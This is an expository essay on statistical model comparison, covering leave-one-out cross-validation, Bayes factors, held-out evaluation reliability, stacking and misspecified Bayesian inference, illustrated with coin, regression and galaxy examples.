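The forecast after h heads in n tosses is (h + a)/(n + 2a), so a larger a pulls it further towards 0.5. A small pull helps because it reduces the effect of chance variation in the number of heads, but a large one leaves the forecast too close to 0.5. The average loss on new tosses is lowest when a is 1.28, and the leave-one-out choice converges to that value. However, the effect of a on the average loss shrinks like 1/n², and after 100 tosses the loss with a = 0.65 is only about 0.0001 nats per toss higher than with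 a = 1.28.

Watanabe also ran an experiment with 200 data sets of 20 points each, generated from a quadratic curve. Of the hyperparameter values he tried, 0.5 gave the lowest average loss on new data. Leave-one-out selected 0.75 on average, and the resulting forecasts exceeded the lowest possible loss by 0.117 nats. The marginal likelihood selected 2.23 on average, with an excess of 0.125 nats. This gap arises partly because a value of 0.5 makes the prior improper, and the marginal likelihood can compare only proper priors. A single split into training and held-out data did worse than either, with an excess of 0.143 nats, because its choices varied so much between data sets.

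Watanabe's result concerns the average over data sets. In any particular data set, leave-one-out can be systematically misleading, because it tends to overestimate the candidate's actual loss when that loss is low and underestimate it when the loss is high. Suppose a coin is fair and the investigator fits the wide candidate to 100 tosses. If 50 are heads, the leave-one-out loss is 0.703 nats, but the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is exactly right and has an expected loss of 0.693. If 60 are heads, the leave-one-out loss improves to 0.683, even though the forecast probability is 0.598 and its expected loss rises to 0.713.

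### Can leave-one-out support a simple law?

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, object that leave-one-out gives only weak support to a simple model that is true, however much data there is. One of their examples is a general law, such as "all swans are white". The simple model fixes the probability that a swan is white at 1, and the complex model gives that probability a uniform prior.

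After n white swans and no others, the Bayes factor for the law is n + 1, so it reaches 101 to 1 after 100 swans. To get a comparable number from leave-one-out, Gronau and Wagenmakers take the exponential of the difference in total loss, known as the pseudo-Bayes factor. Here it is

(1 + 1/n)ⁿ

This ratio is 2.70 after 100 swans and never exceeds e, about 2.72. As a weight between 0 and 1, the law's support always stays below 0.731. The paper reports the same limit for a coin that lands heads exactly half the time and for normally distributed data with an average of exactly zero.

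In the swan example, the limit also depends on the prior. If the complex model has a Beta(1,5) prior, which favours low proportions of white swans, the factor for the law approaches 148. With a Beta(½,½) prior, the first white swan favours the law by 2 to 1, but further white swans reduce the factor towards 1.65 and also help the complex model forecast the next swan. Gronau and Wagenmakers conclude that leave-one-out does not compare the models as researchers originally proposed them, because it first updates both on all but one observation, and the complex model gains more from that.

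Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman point out in their reply, *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, that the examples are M-closed. But they recommend cross-validation for the M-open case, where the Bayes factor also settles on a single model, even though that model is false.

Their other main argument is that the two models become almost indistinguishable. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the wide model's posterior for the bias is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Vehtari and colleagues therefore see little difference between reporting that the fair model is best and reporting that the wide model is best with a bias of about one half. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on Gelman's blog, describes the fair model's weight of 0.73 as surprisingly high, since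 two models with practically the same forecasts should get about half each. Vehtari and colleagues also object to converting the losses into weights without considering the uncertainty in the losses. If there is no clear winner, they advise averaging or expanding the models. For nested models, where the complex model contains the simple one, they usually prefer the complex one, provided it passes checks, because it is less likely to understate the uncertainty.

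In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) reply that psychologists build models to explain behaviour and use prediction only as a means to that end. A psychologist may need evidence that a treatment leaves a mental process unchanged, which is a different conclusion from "the effect is close to zero". They also think some simple laws are exactly true. For example, if an experiment shows half its pictures on the left and half on the right in random order, and nobody can see the future, people guess the next side correctly with probability exactly one half.

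They also reject the appeal to the M-open case. Suppose a transplanted tumour takes hold in a mouse with probability (½)ᵏ, where k is the number of genes involved, and one of six transplants succeeds. With equal prior probabilities for k from 1 to 10, Bayes' rule gives k = 3 a probability of 27 percent, whether the investigator calls k a parameter or treats its ten values as ten models. If assigning probabilities to false models makes no sense, then neither should assigning them to false parameter values. Yet leave-one-out uses a posterior over parameter values for every forecast.

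Critics also object that leave-one-out uses later observations to predict earlier ones. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) reports Dawid's related warning from 1984 that using the same cases in turn for training and testing can lead to overfitting. The one-step-ahead forecasts in the marginal likelihood avoid this.

Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that leave-one-out cannot establish an exact law. In the coin example, the Bayes factor for the fair candidate over the wide one rises from 8 after 50 heads in 100 tosses to 80 after 5,000 in 10,000, while the pseudo-Bayes factor stays at 2.7. But their argument matters only when an exact law is a serious possibility, and even then the strength of the evidence depends on how wide the alternative's prior is. Biologists who compare models of evolution, for instance, know that all of them are simplifications. *Identifying the Best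 Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the best approximation among them, and recommends leave-one-out.

In their commentary on the dispute, Richard Shiffrin and Suyog Chandramouli avoid the problem by comparing hypotheses that do not overlap, such as a bias between 0.49 and 0.51 and a bias outside that range. If the coin is fair, the second hypothesis's forecasts never settle at 0.5, so its extra loss per toss does not shrink to zero and the evidence against it keeps growing.

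### Finding the true candidate and predicting well

Jun Shao proved in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation is inconsistent for choosing between linear regressions. Cross-validation can achieve selection consistency if the investigator holds out much more of the data. Fong and Holmes report that the held-out share must approach 100 percent as the sample grows. The training set must still grow without limit, though. For example, one might train on 1,000 of 10,000 observations, or 30,000 of a million.

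This seems backwards, since it means training each candidate on a small part of the data. The reason is that a flexible candidate with little training data makes noticeably worse forecasts than a true simple one, and a large held-out set makes the difference easy to detect. The fair and wide coin candidates show how this works. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the number of heads differs from half, and let m be the number of training tosses. In large samples, cross-validation averaged over all possible splits prefers the wide candidate when

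z² > 1 + n/m

For leave-one-out, m is almost n, so the threshold for z² is 2. With a fair coin, z² exceeds 2 in 16 percent of samples, whether there are a thousand tosses or a billion. If m/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the threshold rises without limit and the error rate falls to zero. The Bayes factor is consistent for a similar reason, because it favours the wide candidate only when z² exceeds about ln(2n/π), which also rises without limit.

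A higher threshold makes it harder to notice a coin that really is slightly biased. With 10,000 tosses, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Threshold for z² | Chooses the wide candidate if the bias is 0.50 | Chooses the wide candidate if the bias is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 16% | 72% |
| Cross-validation, training on half | 3 | 8% | 61% |
| Bayes factor | 8.8 | 0.3% | 17% |
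| Cross-validation, training on a tenth | 11 | 0.1% | 9% |

When the coin's bias is 0.51, the fair candidate's expected log loss is 0.0002 nats per toss above the minimum, an excess about four times the wide candidate's. The rules that most reliably select the fair candidate when the coin is fair are therefore the most likely to select the worse forecaster at this bias.

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that, in regression, no selection rule avoids this conflict. A rule predicts at the best rate if its worst-case extra loss, over all possible true parameter values, shrinks as fast as any method allows. For the coin, that rate is 1/n, and always using the wide candidate achieves it. A selection-consistent rule has to raise its threshold indefinitely, so at every sample size there are small biases that it usually misses. These biases shrink as the sample grows, but so slowly that n times the worst-case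 extra loss increases without limit. Yang showed that rules that adapt their threshold to the data have the same problem, and that Bayesian model averaging cannot predict at the best rate either.

The theorem is about the worst case at each sample size. For any fixed bias, a consistent rule eventually chooses the right candidate and forecasts well. The losses in the coin example are also small. But an investigator who is sure that no simple candidate is exactly true gains nothing from selection consistency, so has little reason to accept worse forecasts to get it.

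## When a comparison on unseen data can be trusted

An investigator who cares more about good forecasts than about finding the true candidate can rank the candidates by their held-out losses, but that ranking may be wrong. It is reliable under five conditions:

1. The held-out set is large enough to reveal the difference between the candidates.
2. The list of candidates is short for the amount of held-out data.
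3. Future cases resemble the held-out ones.
4. The loss matches the investigator's purpose and has a finite variance.
5. The candidates train on about as much data in the comparison as they will in use.

### Enough data for the difference

For the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, always announcing 0.5 beats always announcing 0.7 by only 0.0024 nats per toss on average. But each head favours 0.7 by 0.34 nats and each tail favours 0.5 by 0.51, so the difference on a single toss has a standard deviation of 0.415 nats, about 170 times its mean. Averaging over n tosses divides the standard deviation by √n. For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, the investigator needs

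n = (2 × 0.4151/0.002447)² ≈ 115,000 tosses

The worse candidate wins 44 percent of the time with 1,000 tosses, 28 percent with 10,000, and about 2 percent with 115,000.

Hardly anyone would collect that many tosses, because the wrong choice loses only 2.4 nats over the next thousand. Mistakes that lose more are easier to avoid. Choosing 0.5 over 0.6 loses 0.020 nats per toss, and about 390 tosses are enough to separate those two forecasts by two standard errors.

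In practice the investigator has to estimate the standard deviation from the data. With leave-one-out, the usual method is to take the difference between the two candidates' losses on each observation, find the standard deviation of these n differences, and multiply it by √n to get a standard error for the total difference. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, tested this method on data simulated from known distributions. They compared two linear regressions, one with an extra predictor, on 2,000 data sets for each setting. The standard error was usually too small when the data sets were small or the candidates made similar predictions.

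The standard error of a leave-one-out comparison can be unreliable, partly because each observation helps to train the forecasts of all the others, so the n differences are not independent. The coin is an extreme example. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the wide candidate gives every held-out toss a probability of 50/101, whether it was a head or a tail. Each toss therefore favours the fair candidate by the same amount, and the total leave-one-out lead is 0.995 nats with a standard error of zero. Yet when the wide candidate is trained on all 100 tosses, it gives the next head a probability of exactly 0.5, so the fair candidate has no lead in predicting the next toss.

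If the extra predictor has no effect, the distribution of leave-one-out's error stays lopsided however large the sample becomes. Sivula and colleagues found similar behaviour with count data, curved relationships and ten-fold cross-validation. This does not worry them much, because the investigator loses little by choosing either of two models that make nearly the same predictions. Someone who wants to know whether the extra predictor matters can also look directly at the posterior for its effect.

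Outliers are a more serious problem. When one observation was about 20 standard deviations from the candidates' predictions, leave-one-out became biased and could exaggerate the difference, understate it or favour the wrong candidate. Sivula and colleagues therefore recommend checking and improving the candidates before comparing them. This advice applies even to investigators who chose cross-validation because all their candidates are wrong, since the method can work with false candidates but not with ones that miss the data this badly. Sivula and colleagues also consider the standard error less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations, even for good candidates.

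*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing between two candidates only if their total leave-one-out losses differ by more than 4 nats. Below that, the standard error is likely to be too small, and the investigator can average the candidates, keep both, or use the more complex one with sensible priors. But 4 nats is not always enough. The coin forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 have an expected difference of 4 nats after about 1,600 tosses, when the standard error is about 17 nats. The investigator should therefore treat the rule as a minimum and still compare the difference with its standard error.

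### Few candidates for the amount of data

With many candidates, some will do well on the held-out set by luck. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, a short derivation gives an upper bound on the effect of luck.

Let L be a candidate's expected loss and L̂ its average loss on n independent held-out cases. Hoeffding's lemma states that if a quantity X has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1, the expected value of e^(sX) is at most e^(s²/8) for any s. Multiplying this over n cases, and using the fact that a positive quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, gives

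P(L̂ − L ≥ ε) ≤ e^(ns²/8 − nsε)

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so the probability that a candidate's score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of K candidates is at most K times as large. Setting the total to 5 percent and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40K)/(2n))

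With 95 percent confidence, then, every score is within ε of the truth. The winner's expected loss is at most ε above its score. Its score is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most ε above that candidate's expected loss. The winner is therefore within 2ε of the best candidate:

| Candidates | Held-out cases | Winner's expected loss is at most this far above the best |
|---|---|---|
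| 20 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.06 |

Making the list 50,000 times as long widens the margin by only about 60 percent, because K appears inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Even when the winner is a good choice, its score usually overstates how good it is. Suppose 20 candidates make independent errors, each on 30 percent of cases. On 1,000 held-out cases, the luckiest will have an error rate of about 27.3 percent, and an investigator who reports that figure will understate its true error rate of 30 percent.

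McLatchie and Vehtari estimate this inflation from the scores themselves. They suppose that no candidate is really better than a simple baseline, so that the candidates' leads over it are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The largest of K such draws is then about S standard deviations above zero, where

S = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. S is 0.67 for two candidates, 1.96 for 20 and 2.58 for 100. They estimate the standard deviation from the upper half of the observed leads. If it is 2 nats and there are 100 candidates, luck alone would produce a lead of about 5 nats, so the 4-nat rule for two candidates no longer protects the investigator.

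In a test on 100 simulated observations, each candidate model used one predictor. With 100 candidates, the selected model's score was badly inflated unless the one real effect was larger than about 0.3 (the outcome had a standard deviation of 1). The selected model still predicted nearly as well as the best candidate, so an inflated score does not necessarily mean a bad choice.

The damage can build up when the investigator makes many choices in a row. In forward search, for example, the investigator adds whichever predictor improves the leave-one-out score most, then repeats this with the remaining predictors. When luck could explain a gain, McLatchie and Vehtari subtract 1.5 times the gain expected from luck. They subtract more than the expected gain because Watanabe found that candidates with unusually good leave-one-out scores tend to predict new data worse than average. The figure of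 1.5 comes from a single example of his.

In simulations with 100 predictors, 15 of which mattered, the corrected scores stopped improving at about the point where extra predictors stopped helping. The correction was slightly too small with only 100 observations. It also assumes that the candidates' scores are independent, which is doubtful when their predictions are similar. A slower alternative is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection within each training set and tests the winner on data not used to choose it.

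### Reusing the held-out set

The bound in the table requires the investigator to fix the list of candidates before seeing any held-out scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that analysts usually look at a score, change the candidate and try again, which can easily overfit the held-out set.

Suppose the held-out set contains 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes that nobody can predict better than chance. An analyst submits 101 lists of random guesses and learns only whether each list was right more than half the time. The analyst flips every guess in the lists that were not, and combines all 101 lists by majority vote. The lists then match about 51.3 percent of the outcomes on average, and the vote matches about 60 percent, although its accuracy on new cases is still 50 percent.

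If the analyst had fixed 102 candidates in advance, the bound would have put all their scores within 6.4 percentage points of their true values, with 95 percent confidence. The majority vote's score is off by 10 points because the analyst used information about the held-out outcomes to build the vote, then scored it on the same outcomes. The analyst tried only 102 candidates, but the 101 answers could have led to 2¹⁰¹ different votes. Counting all of those gives a valid margin for a single score, but at 19 points it is too wide to be very useful.

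Dwork and colleagues show that limits on description length, which work similarly, can give valid guarantees when analysts reuse data. They also use differential privacy, which adds randomness to the answers analysts receive so that no single case affects them much. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a related algorithm by Blum and Hardt that keeps the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions accurate. The simplest protection is to keep a second held-out set and use it once, to score the winner. With 1,000 cases in that set, the score is within 0.043 of the winner's expected loss with 95 percent confidence.

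### Future cases like the held-out ones

The bounds so far assume that the held-out cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If the cases depend on one another, a large held-out set may contain little information. Dawid's sticky coin, for example, repeats its last result 80 percent of the time, so the investigator needs about four times as many tosses to estimate its proportion of heads as accurately as an ordinary coin's.

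When data are dependent within groups, the held-out score can also measure the wrong kind of forecast. In the earlier example, blood pressure fell by an average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mmHg at five clinics. If the investigator holds out one patient at a time, a candidate that estimates each clinic's average from its many other patients will be almost exactly right. If the investigator holds out a whole clinic and forecasts its average from the other four, the forecast is wrong by 1.5 mmHg on average. Holding out single patients is right for forecasting new patients at the same clinics, but someone who plans to use the drug elsewhere should hold out whole clinics. The comparison then has only five cases, since the number of groups probably matters more than the number of patients, as Sivula and colleagues suggest.

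The order of the data can matter just as much. For the coin that gave 60 heads followed by 40 tails, the leave-one-out losses of the narrow, wide and fair candidates are 0.681, 0.683 and 0.693 nats. If the investigator instead trains them on the first 60 tosses and scores their forecasts of the last 40, the losses are 1.17, 4.13 and 0.69. The fair candidate moves from last to first, and the wide candidate does worst because, after 60 heads in a row, it gives tails a very low probability. This leave-future-out method is a more relevant test for an investigator who wants to predict the future, although it would not have revealed the change if the data had ended at toss 60.

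Even without dependence, the population may change. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, recall a 2001 exchange between the statisticians Leo Breiman and David Cox. Breiman argued that accuracy on a test set is the criterion for a good model. He agreed with Cox's reply that this might work for situations like those in the data, but that prediction under quite different conditions is hazardous without some understanding of the underlying process.

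Dominitz and Manski want to replace cross-validation with a theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The investigator lists every population that might have produced the training data and every population to which the forecasts might apply. For every combination of these populations, the investigator works out each procedure's average performance over all the training samples it might have received. Dominitz and Manski favour choosing between procedures by minimax regret. A procedure's regret is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any available procedure could achieve for the same combination of populations, and the rule picks the procedure whose largest regret is smallest.

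Minimax regret can overturn a held-out ranking, as a simplified example without training data shows. Suppose 10 percent of held-out patients have a disease. One candidate gives every patient a risk of 10 percent and another gives every patient 20 percent. The 10 percent forecast scores 0.037 nats per patient better on the held-out data. But if the disease rate at the next hospital could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent, the largest regret is 0.31 nats for the 10 percent forecast and 0.10 for the 20 percent forecast, so minimax regret favours 20 percent. If the rate could only be between 5 and 15 percent, the largest regrets are 0.017 and 0.094, and minimax regret favours 10 percent.

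The investigator's beliefs about the next hospital therefore determine the result. Dominitz and Manski accept that the list of possible populations has to come from the application, and that the calculations are often hard. Their method requires the investigator to state these beliefs, whereas someone who uses cross-validation can assume, without noticing, that the next hospital will be like the last.

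Their objection that cross-validation uses only one training sample is weaker. Averaging over all possible samples is useful for choosing a procedure before collecting data. But an investigator who already has the data usually wants to know which fitted model will predict better, and Sivula and colleagues treat that as a separate question with its own uncertainty.

In the thread under Steinhardt's essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of a system whose past record misleads people once its abilities change.

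### A loss that fits the purpose and has finite variance

A candidate model can have the lower log loss and still lead to worse decisions. Dominitz and Manski discuss doctors who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating the patient aggressively, based on a forecast of illness. Suppose aggressive treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 20 percent, and that half the patients have a real risk of 5 percent and half 25 percent. One candidate forecasts 5 percent for the low-risk patients and 19 percent for the high-risk ones, while another forecasts 12 and 35 percent. The first has the lower expected log loss, but doctors who relied on it would not treat the high-risk patients aggressively, while doctors who relied on the second would make the right choice for both groups.

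The 5-and-19 candidate is closer to the truth, and its expected log loss is lower by 0.021 nats per patient. But doctors who use it would treat nobody, while the 12-and-35 candidate would lead them to the right decision for every patient. If the investigator knows how the forecasts will be used, they should judge the candidates by the consequences of the resulting decisions.

The loss also needs a finite variance, because otherwise the standard error is meaningless. A normal candidate's log loss depends on the squared error, so its variance depends on the fourth power of the error. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, have a finite variance but an infinite average fourth power. If the data come from such a distribution, two normal candidates that assume different variances still have well-defined expected losses, and one of them is better. But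 the difference between their losses has infinite variance, so the estimated standard error will remain unstable, jumping whenever an extreme observation arrives.

A finite variance is not enough to make a held-out comparison trustworthy if the large losses are rare. For example, an instrument might give an error of 100 in one reading out of a hundred and otherwise have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1. The candidate with mean 1 has a lower expected log loss than the candidate with mean 0, because of the faulty readings. But a held-out set of 100 readings has a 37 percent chance of containing no fault. In that case, the candidate with mean 0 leads by about 50 nats with a standard error of 10. This wrong result looks conclusive because the standard error reflects only the variation in the readings that occurred.

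The same problem arises when a sample contains hundreds of healthy people and nobody with a rare disease. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* recommends adding stronger prior information in that case.

A loss with an upper limit cannot have infinite variance. For instance, if every candidate gives every possible outcome a probability of at least 1 percent, log loss cannot exceed 4.6 nats, and the margins in the table apply once they are multiplied by 4.6. For 20 candidates and 10,000 cases, the winner is then within 0.17 nats of the best. This is a weak guarantee, since the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for the coin differed by only 0.020 nats.

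### As much training data as in use

A held-out score measures how well a candidate predicts after training on part of the data. Investigators usually refit the winner to all the data before using it, and a flexible candidate gains more from the extra observations than a simple one. According to Watanabe, a well-behaved candidate with d parameters, trained on m observations, has an expected loss about d/(2m) above the loss at its best parameter value. The held-out score estimates the loss for the smaller training set, so it includes a larger excess than the refitted candidate will have.

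This can reverse the ranking. Suppose an investigator has 400 rolls of the biased 100-sided die from the earlier example. The fair candidate's expected log loss is always 0.131 nats above the minimum. The flexible candidate's excess is about 0.152 nats after training on 100 rolls and 0.087 after training on all 400. An investigator who trains on 100 rolls and tests on 300 will therefore tend to choose the fair candidate, although the flexible one would predict better after refitting on all 400.

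Leave-one-out cross-validation nearly eliminates this problem, and ten-fold makes it small. But it can be substantial with the small training sets that make cross-validation consistent for model selection. Sivula and colleagues note that investigators can correct for the difference in training size, but rarely do, because the correction makes the estimate more variable.

A comparison can also train the candidates on more data than the chosen model will have in use. If a hospital will fit the chosen model to 50 of its own patients, a comparison that trains on 10,000 will favour candidates that are too flexible for so small a sample. The investigator should instead draw many training sets of 50 and score the forecasts on the remaining patients.

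### Losses as data and a tolerance for near ties

Looking for the best model is often a poor use of data, because small differences between models are hard to detect and matter little. In *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) instead look for the simplest model that is close enough to the best.

In one method, the investigator fills a table with log losses, using a row for each observation and a column for each candidate. The difference between two columns' expected values equals the difference between the candidates' KL divergences, because the unknown entropy cancels. The investigator then fits a multivariate normal distribution to the rows with a weak prior, which gives a joint posterior for all the candidates' expected losses. A joint posterior is useful because two candidates often predict the same observations poorly. The investigator may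 then know the difference between their expected losses accurately, even if each expected loss is very uncertain.

The log losses are not normally distributed, but this hardly affects the result in large samples, because the posterior depends only on their averages, variances and correlations. Choi and colleagues compute the losses on the same data they used to train the candidates, so they add d/(2n) to correct for overfitting in a candidate with d parameters. This correction assumes that the candidate is correctly specified, but they find it works well enough in practice.

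The investigator then chooses a tolerance δ and counts a candidate as close enough if its expected loss is within δ of the lowest on the list. Each candidate's score is the product of two numbers. The first is the posterior probability that the simplest close-enough candidate has the same complexity as this one. The second compares this candidate with others of equal complexity, and stays near 1 if this candidate is tied with the best of them. With enough data, the scores of tied candidates all approach 1, whereas an ordinary posterior would concentrate on one of them almost at random.

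To make δ easier to interpret, Choi and colleagues add a deliberately poor baseline, such as a uniform distribution, and express δ as a share of the improvement from the baseline to the best candidate. A tolerance of 10 percent means the investigator will give up a tenth of that improvement for a simpler model.

Their main example uses the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. Each candidate model describes the velocities as a mixture of k normal distributions. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the ordinary posterior shifted toward more components, and with 4,000 it put k between 10 and 25.

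A few normal curves cannot reproduce the real distribution exactly, so each extra component removes a little more of the misfit. If another component lowers the loss by 0.005 nats per galaxy, the total improvement is 5 nats with 1,000 galaxies and 20 with 4,000. The Occam penalty for its three extra parameters is roughly 1.5 × ln n, which rises only from 10.4 to 12.4 nats. The ordinary posterior therefore favors leaving the component out in the smaller sample and including it in the larger one, although the improvement per galaxy is tiny in both.

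At each fixed tolerance that Choi and colleagues examined, the scores concentrated on one value of k instead of drifting as the sample grew. An investigator needed more than eight components only if they would give up less than 1 percent of the possible improvement.

They also applied the method to the genes of 8,454 brook trout, to estimate how many ancestral populations the fish came from. A popular rule of thumb strongly favoured two populations. By their method, two populations fitted hardly better than one, and the fit improved substantially only with three or four. Four captured about 65 percent of the possible improvement.

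In simulations with seven candidates, the target was the simplest candidate within the tolerance. Their method identified it more accurately on average than ordinary posterior probabilities and several other methods, at every sample size and tolerance. This comparison favours their method, because most of the other methods do not look for that target. Ordinary posterior probabilities were competitive only at the tightest tolerance, where the target was the true candidate.

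The method handles near ties well because it separates uncertainty about the losses from the question of how much loss matters. But it requires independent observations and log losses with finite variance, and Choi and colleagues warn that it may otherwise be unstable or overconfident. It is also slow with many candidates, because it has to estimate the correlation between every pair.

### Beliefs that held-out data cannot test

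The investigator controls the size of the held-out set, the number of candidates and the amount of training data, and can check all three by keeping careful records. The choice of loss depends on what the investigator values. The other requirements are beliefs about the world: that the cases are independent, that no rare outcome would reverse the ranking, and that the future will be like the past.

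Data can count against some of these beliefs. Sixty heads followed by 40 tails is strong evidence against independence, and one faulty reading shows that faults occur. But a held-out set without faults does not rule them out, and no finite sample can prove that a variance is finite.

Watanabe argues that a Bayesian has usually already accepted some of the assumptions behind a held-out comparison. Anyone who writes down a prior and a likelihood for independent observations treats the data as exchangeable. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked an unknown distribution and then drawn every observation from it independently. In Watanabe's view, someone who rejects the existence of such a distribution should also reject the candidate model. This is a fair reply to a Bayesian who believes in the candidates but objects to those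 assumptions. It is less reassuring for an investigator who knows that the candidates are wrong, because exchangeability may be one of their false assumptions.

Held-out data cannot test whether the source of the data will change later. The recorded cases are the same whether or not the source changes afterwards, so each candidate's held-out score is the same too. An investigator can hold out the most recent year, or a whole hospital, to see how well the candidates would have predicted after an earlier change. The investigator has to judge from knowledge of medicine or hospitals whether the next change will be similar.

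## When a mixture of candidates predicts better than any one of them

A held-out comparison usually ends with the investigator choosing one candidate. But sometimes every candidate forecasts badly and an average of their forecasts is excellent. Take a fair coin and two candidates that fix its bias at 0.2 and 0.8. Each candidate's expected log loss is

−½ × ln 0.2 − ½ × ln 0.8 = 0.916 nats

Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights gives heads a probability of 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.693 nats, the lowest possible for a fair coin.

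### Why Bayesian averaging gives up the mixture

Bayesian model averaging weights the candidates' forecasts by their posterior probabilities. The probabilities start out equal, but the odds between the two coins follow a random walk. Nearly all the weight therefore soon moves to one candidate, and the expected loss returns to 0.916 nats.

This happens because Bayes' rule treats the candidates as rival explanations of the whole sequence, as if someone had picked one of the two coins at the start and tossed it every time. The mixture that forecasts well corresponds to picking a coin again at random before each toss. If the same coin is used throughout, the probability of two heads in a row is ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.34. If a coin is picked before each toss, the probability is 0.25, which is correct for a fair coin.

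The ln K bound still holds, so Bayesian averaging predicts at most 0.69 nats worse than the better of the two candidates. But over 100 tosses, the fixed equal mixture predicts better than either candidate by 22 nats on average.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture itself predict well. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992 for predictions that consist of a single number, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole predictive distributions. With log loss, the weights wₖ maximise

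(1/n) × Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) )

where no weight is negative, the weights sum to one, and the forecasts are the leave-one-out ones. For the coin with 55 heads in 100 tosses, the best mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55. This requires a weight of 58 percent on 0.8 and 42 percent on 0.2, and the expected loss on further tosses is 0.698 nats.

Yao and colleagues first tested stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. Their eight candidates were normal distributions with variance 1 and means from 1 to 8 in steps of 1. Bayesian averaging settles on the candidate with mean 3, which has a KL divergence of 0.080 nats from the true distribution. A mixture with 60 percent of the weight on mean 3 and 40 percent on mean 4 has a divergence of about 0.011 nats. Stacking predicted better than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples.

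They then added extra copies of the candidate with mean 4 to the list. If every entry gets the same prior probability, each copy increases the total weight that Bayesian averaging gives to that candidate's forecast, and the averaged predictions got worse. Stacking was unaffected, because the copies do not change which mixtures are possible.

In another simulation, the outcome depended on 15 predictors but each candidate used only one, so no candidate was true. Stacking generally predicted best among seven methods in samples of 5 to 200. Bayesian averaging beat choosing a single model in small samples, but lost this advantage as the samples grew and its weight moved to one candidate.

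When Yao and colleagues included the true model among the candidates, stacking and most of the other methods gave it nearly all the weight in large samples. Bayesian averaging did much worse, which they blame on the priors for the coefficients. This is consistent with the theorem that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true model if it is among the candidates, because a badly chosen prior can delay that result well beyond the sample sizes they tried. Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and they found leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

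Stacking can produce only weighted averages of the candidates' forecasts. In the 15-predictor simulation, each observation depends on the sum of the predictors' effects, which no weighted average of one-predictor models can reproduce. Yao and colleagues prefer to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, and recommend stacking when that is too difficult.

### A posterior that prefers needless complexity

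An investigator could repair the coin example by adding a fair coin to the list. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found a more worrying failure, in which the posterior favoured much worse candidates even though the best one was on the list from the start.

Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, gives the details of the main experiment. There were 50 possible predictors, and the observations were of two kinds, equally common:

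- In ordinary observations, the predictors were independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus normal noise with variance 1/20.
- In easy observations, all the predictors and the outcome were exactly zero.

The candidates were linear regressions using the first p predictors, for every p from 0 to 50, and the prior favoured small values of p. Every candidate wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance for all observations. The best candidate used four predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of observation. It had the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error, and it described the effects of the predictors exactly.

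Across 30 runs, the posterior put most of its probability on regressions with far too many predictors. Up to about 100 observations, the squared error of its forecasts was about three times the lowest achievable. The errors were also larger than the posterior implied. It recovered in large samples, but needed many more observations when there were 100 possible predictors. When the noise really was constant, Bayesian updating worked very well with either number of possible predictors.

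Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the posterior would never recover if there were infinitely many predictors, but experiments cannot prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem. Van Ommen admits that the regression example was "evilly chosen", but the effect persists on a smaller scale when the easy observations are only close to zero.

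The easy observations agree perfectly with the best candidate, but they cause trouble because a mixture of bad regressions can imitate noise that varies between observations, which no single candidate can do. When every predictor is zero, regressions with very different coefficients all forecast roughly zero, so their mixture is narrow. For other observations their forecasts disagree, so the mixture is wide.

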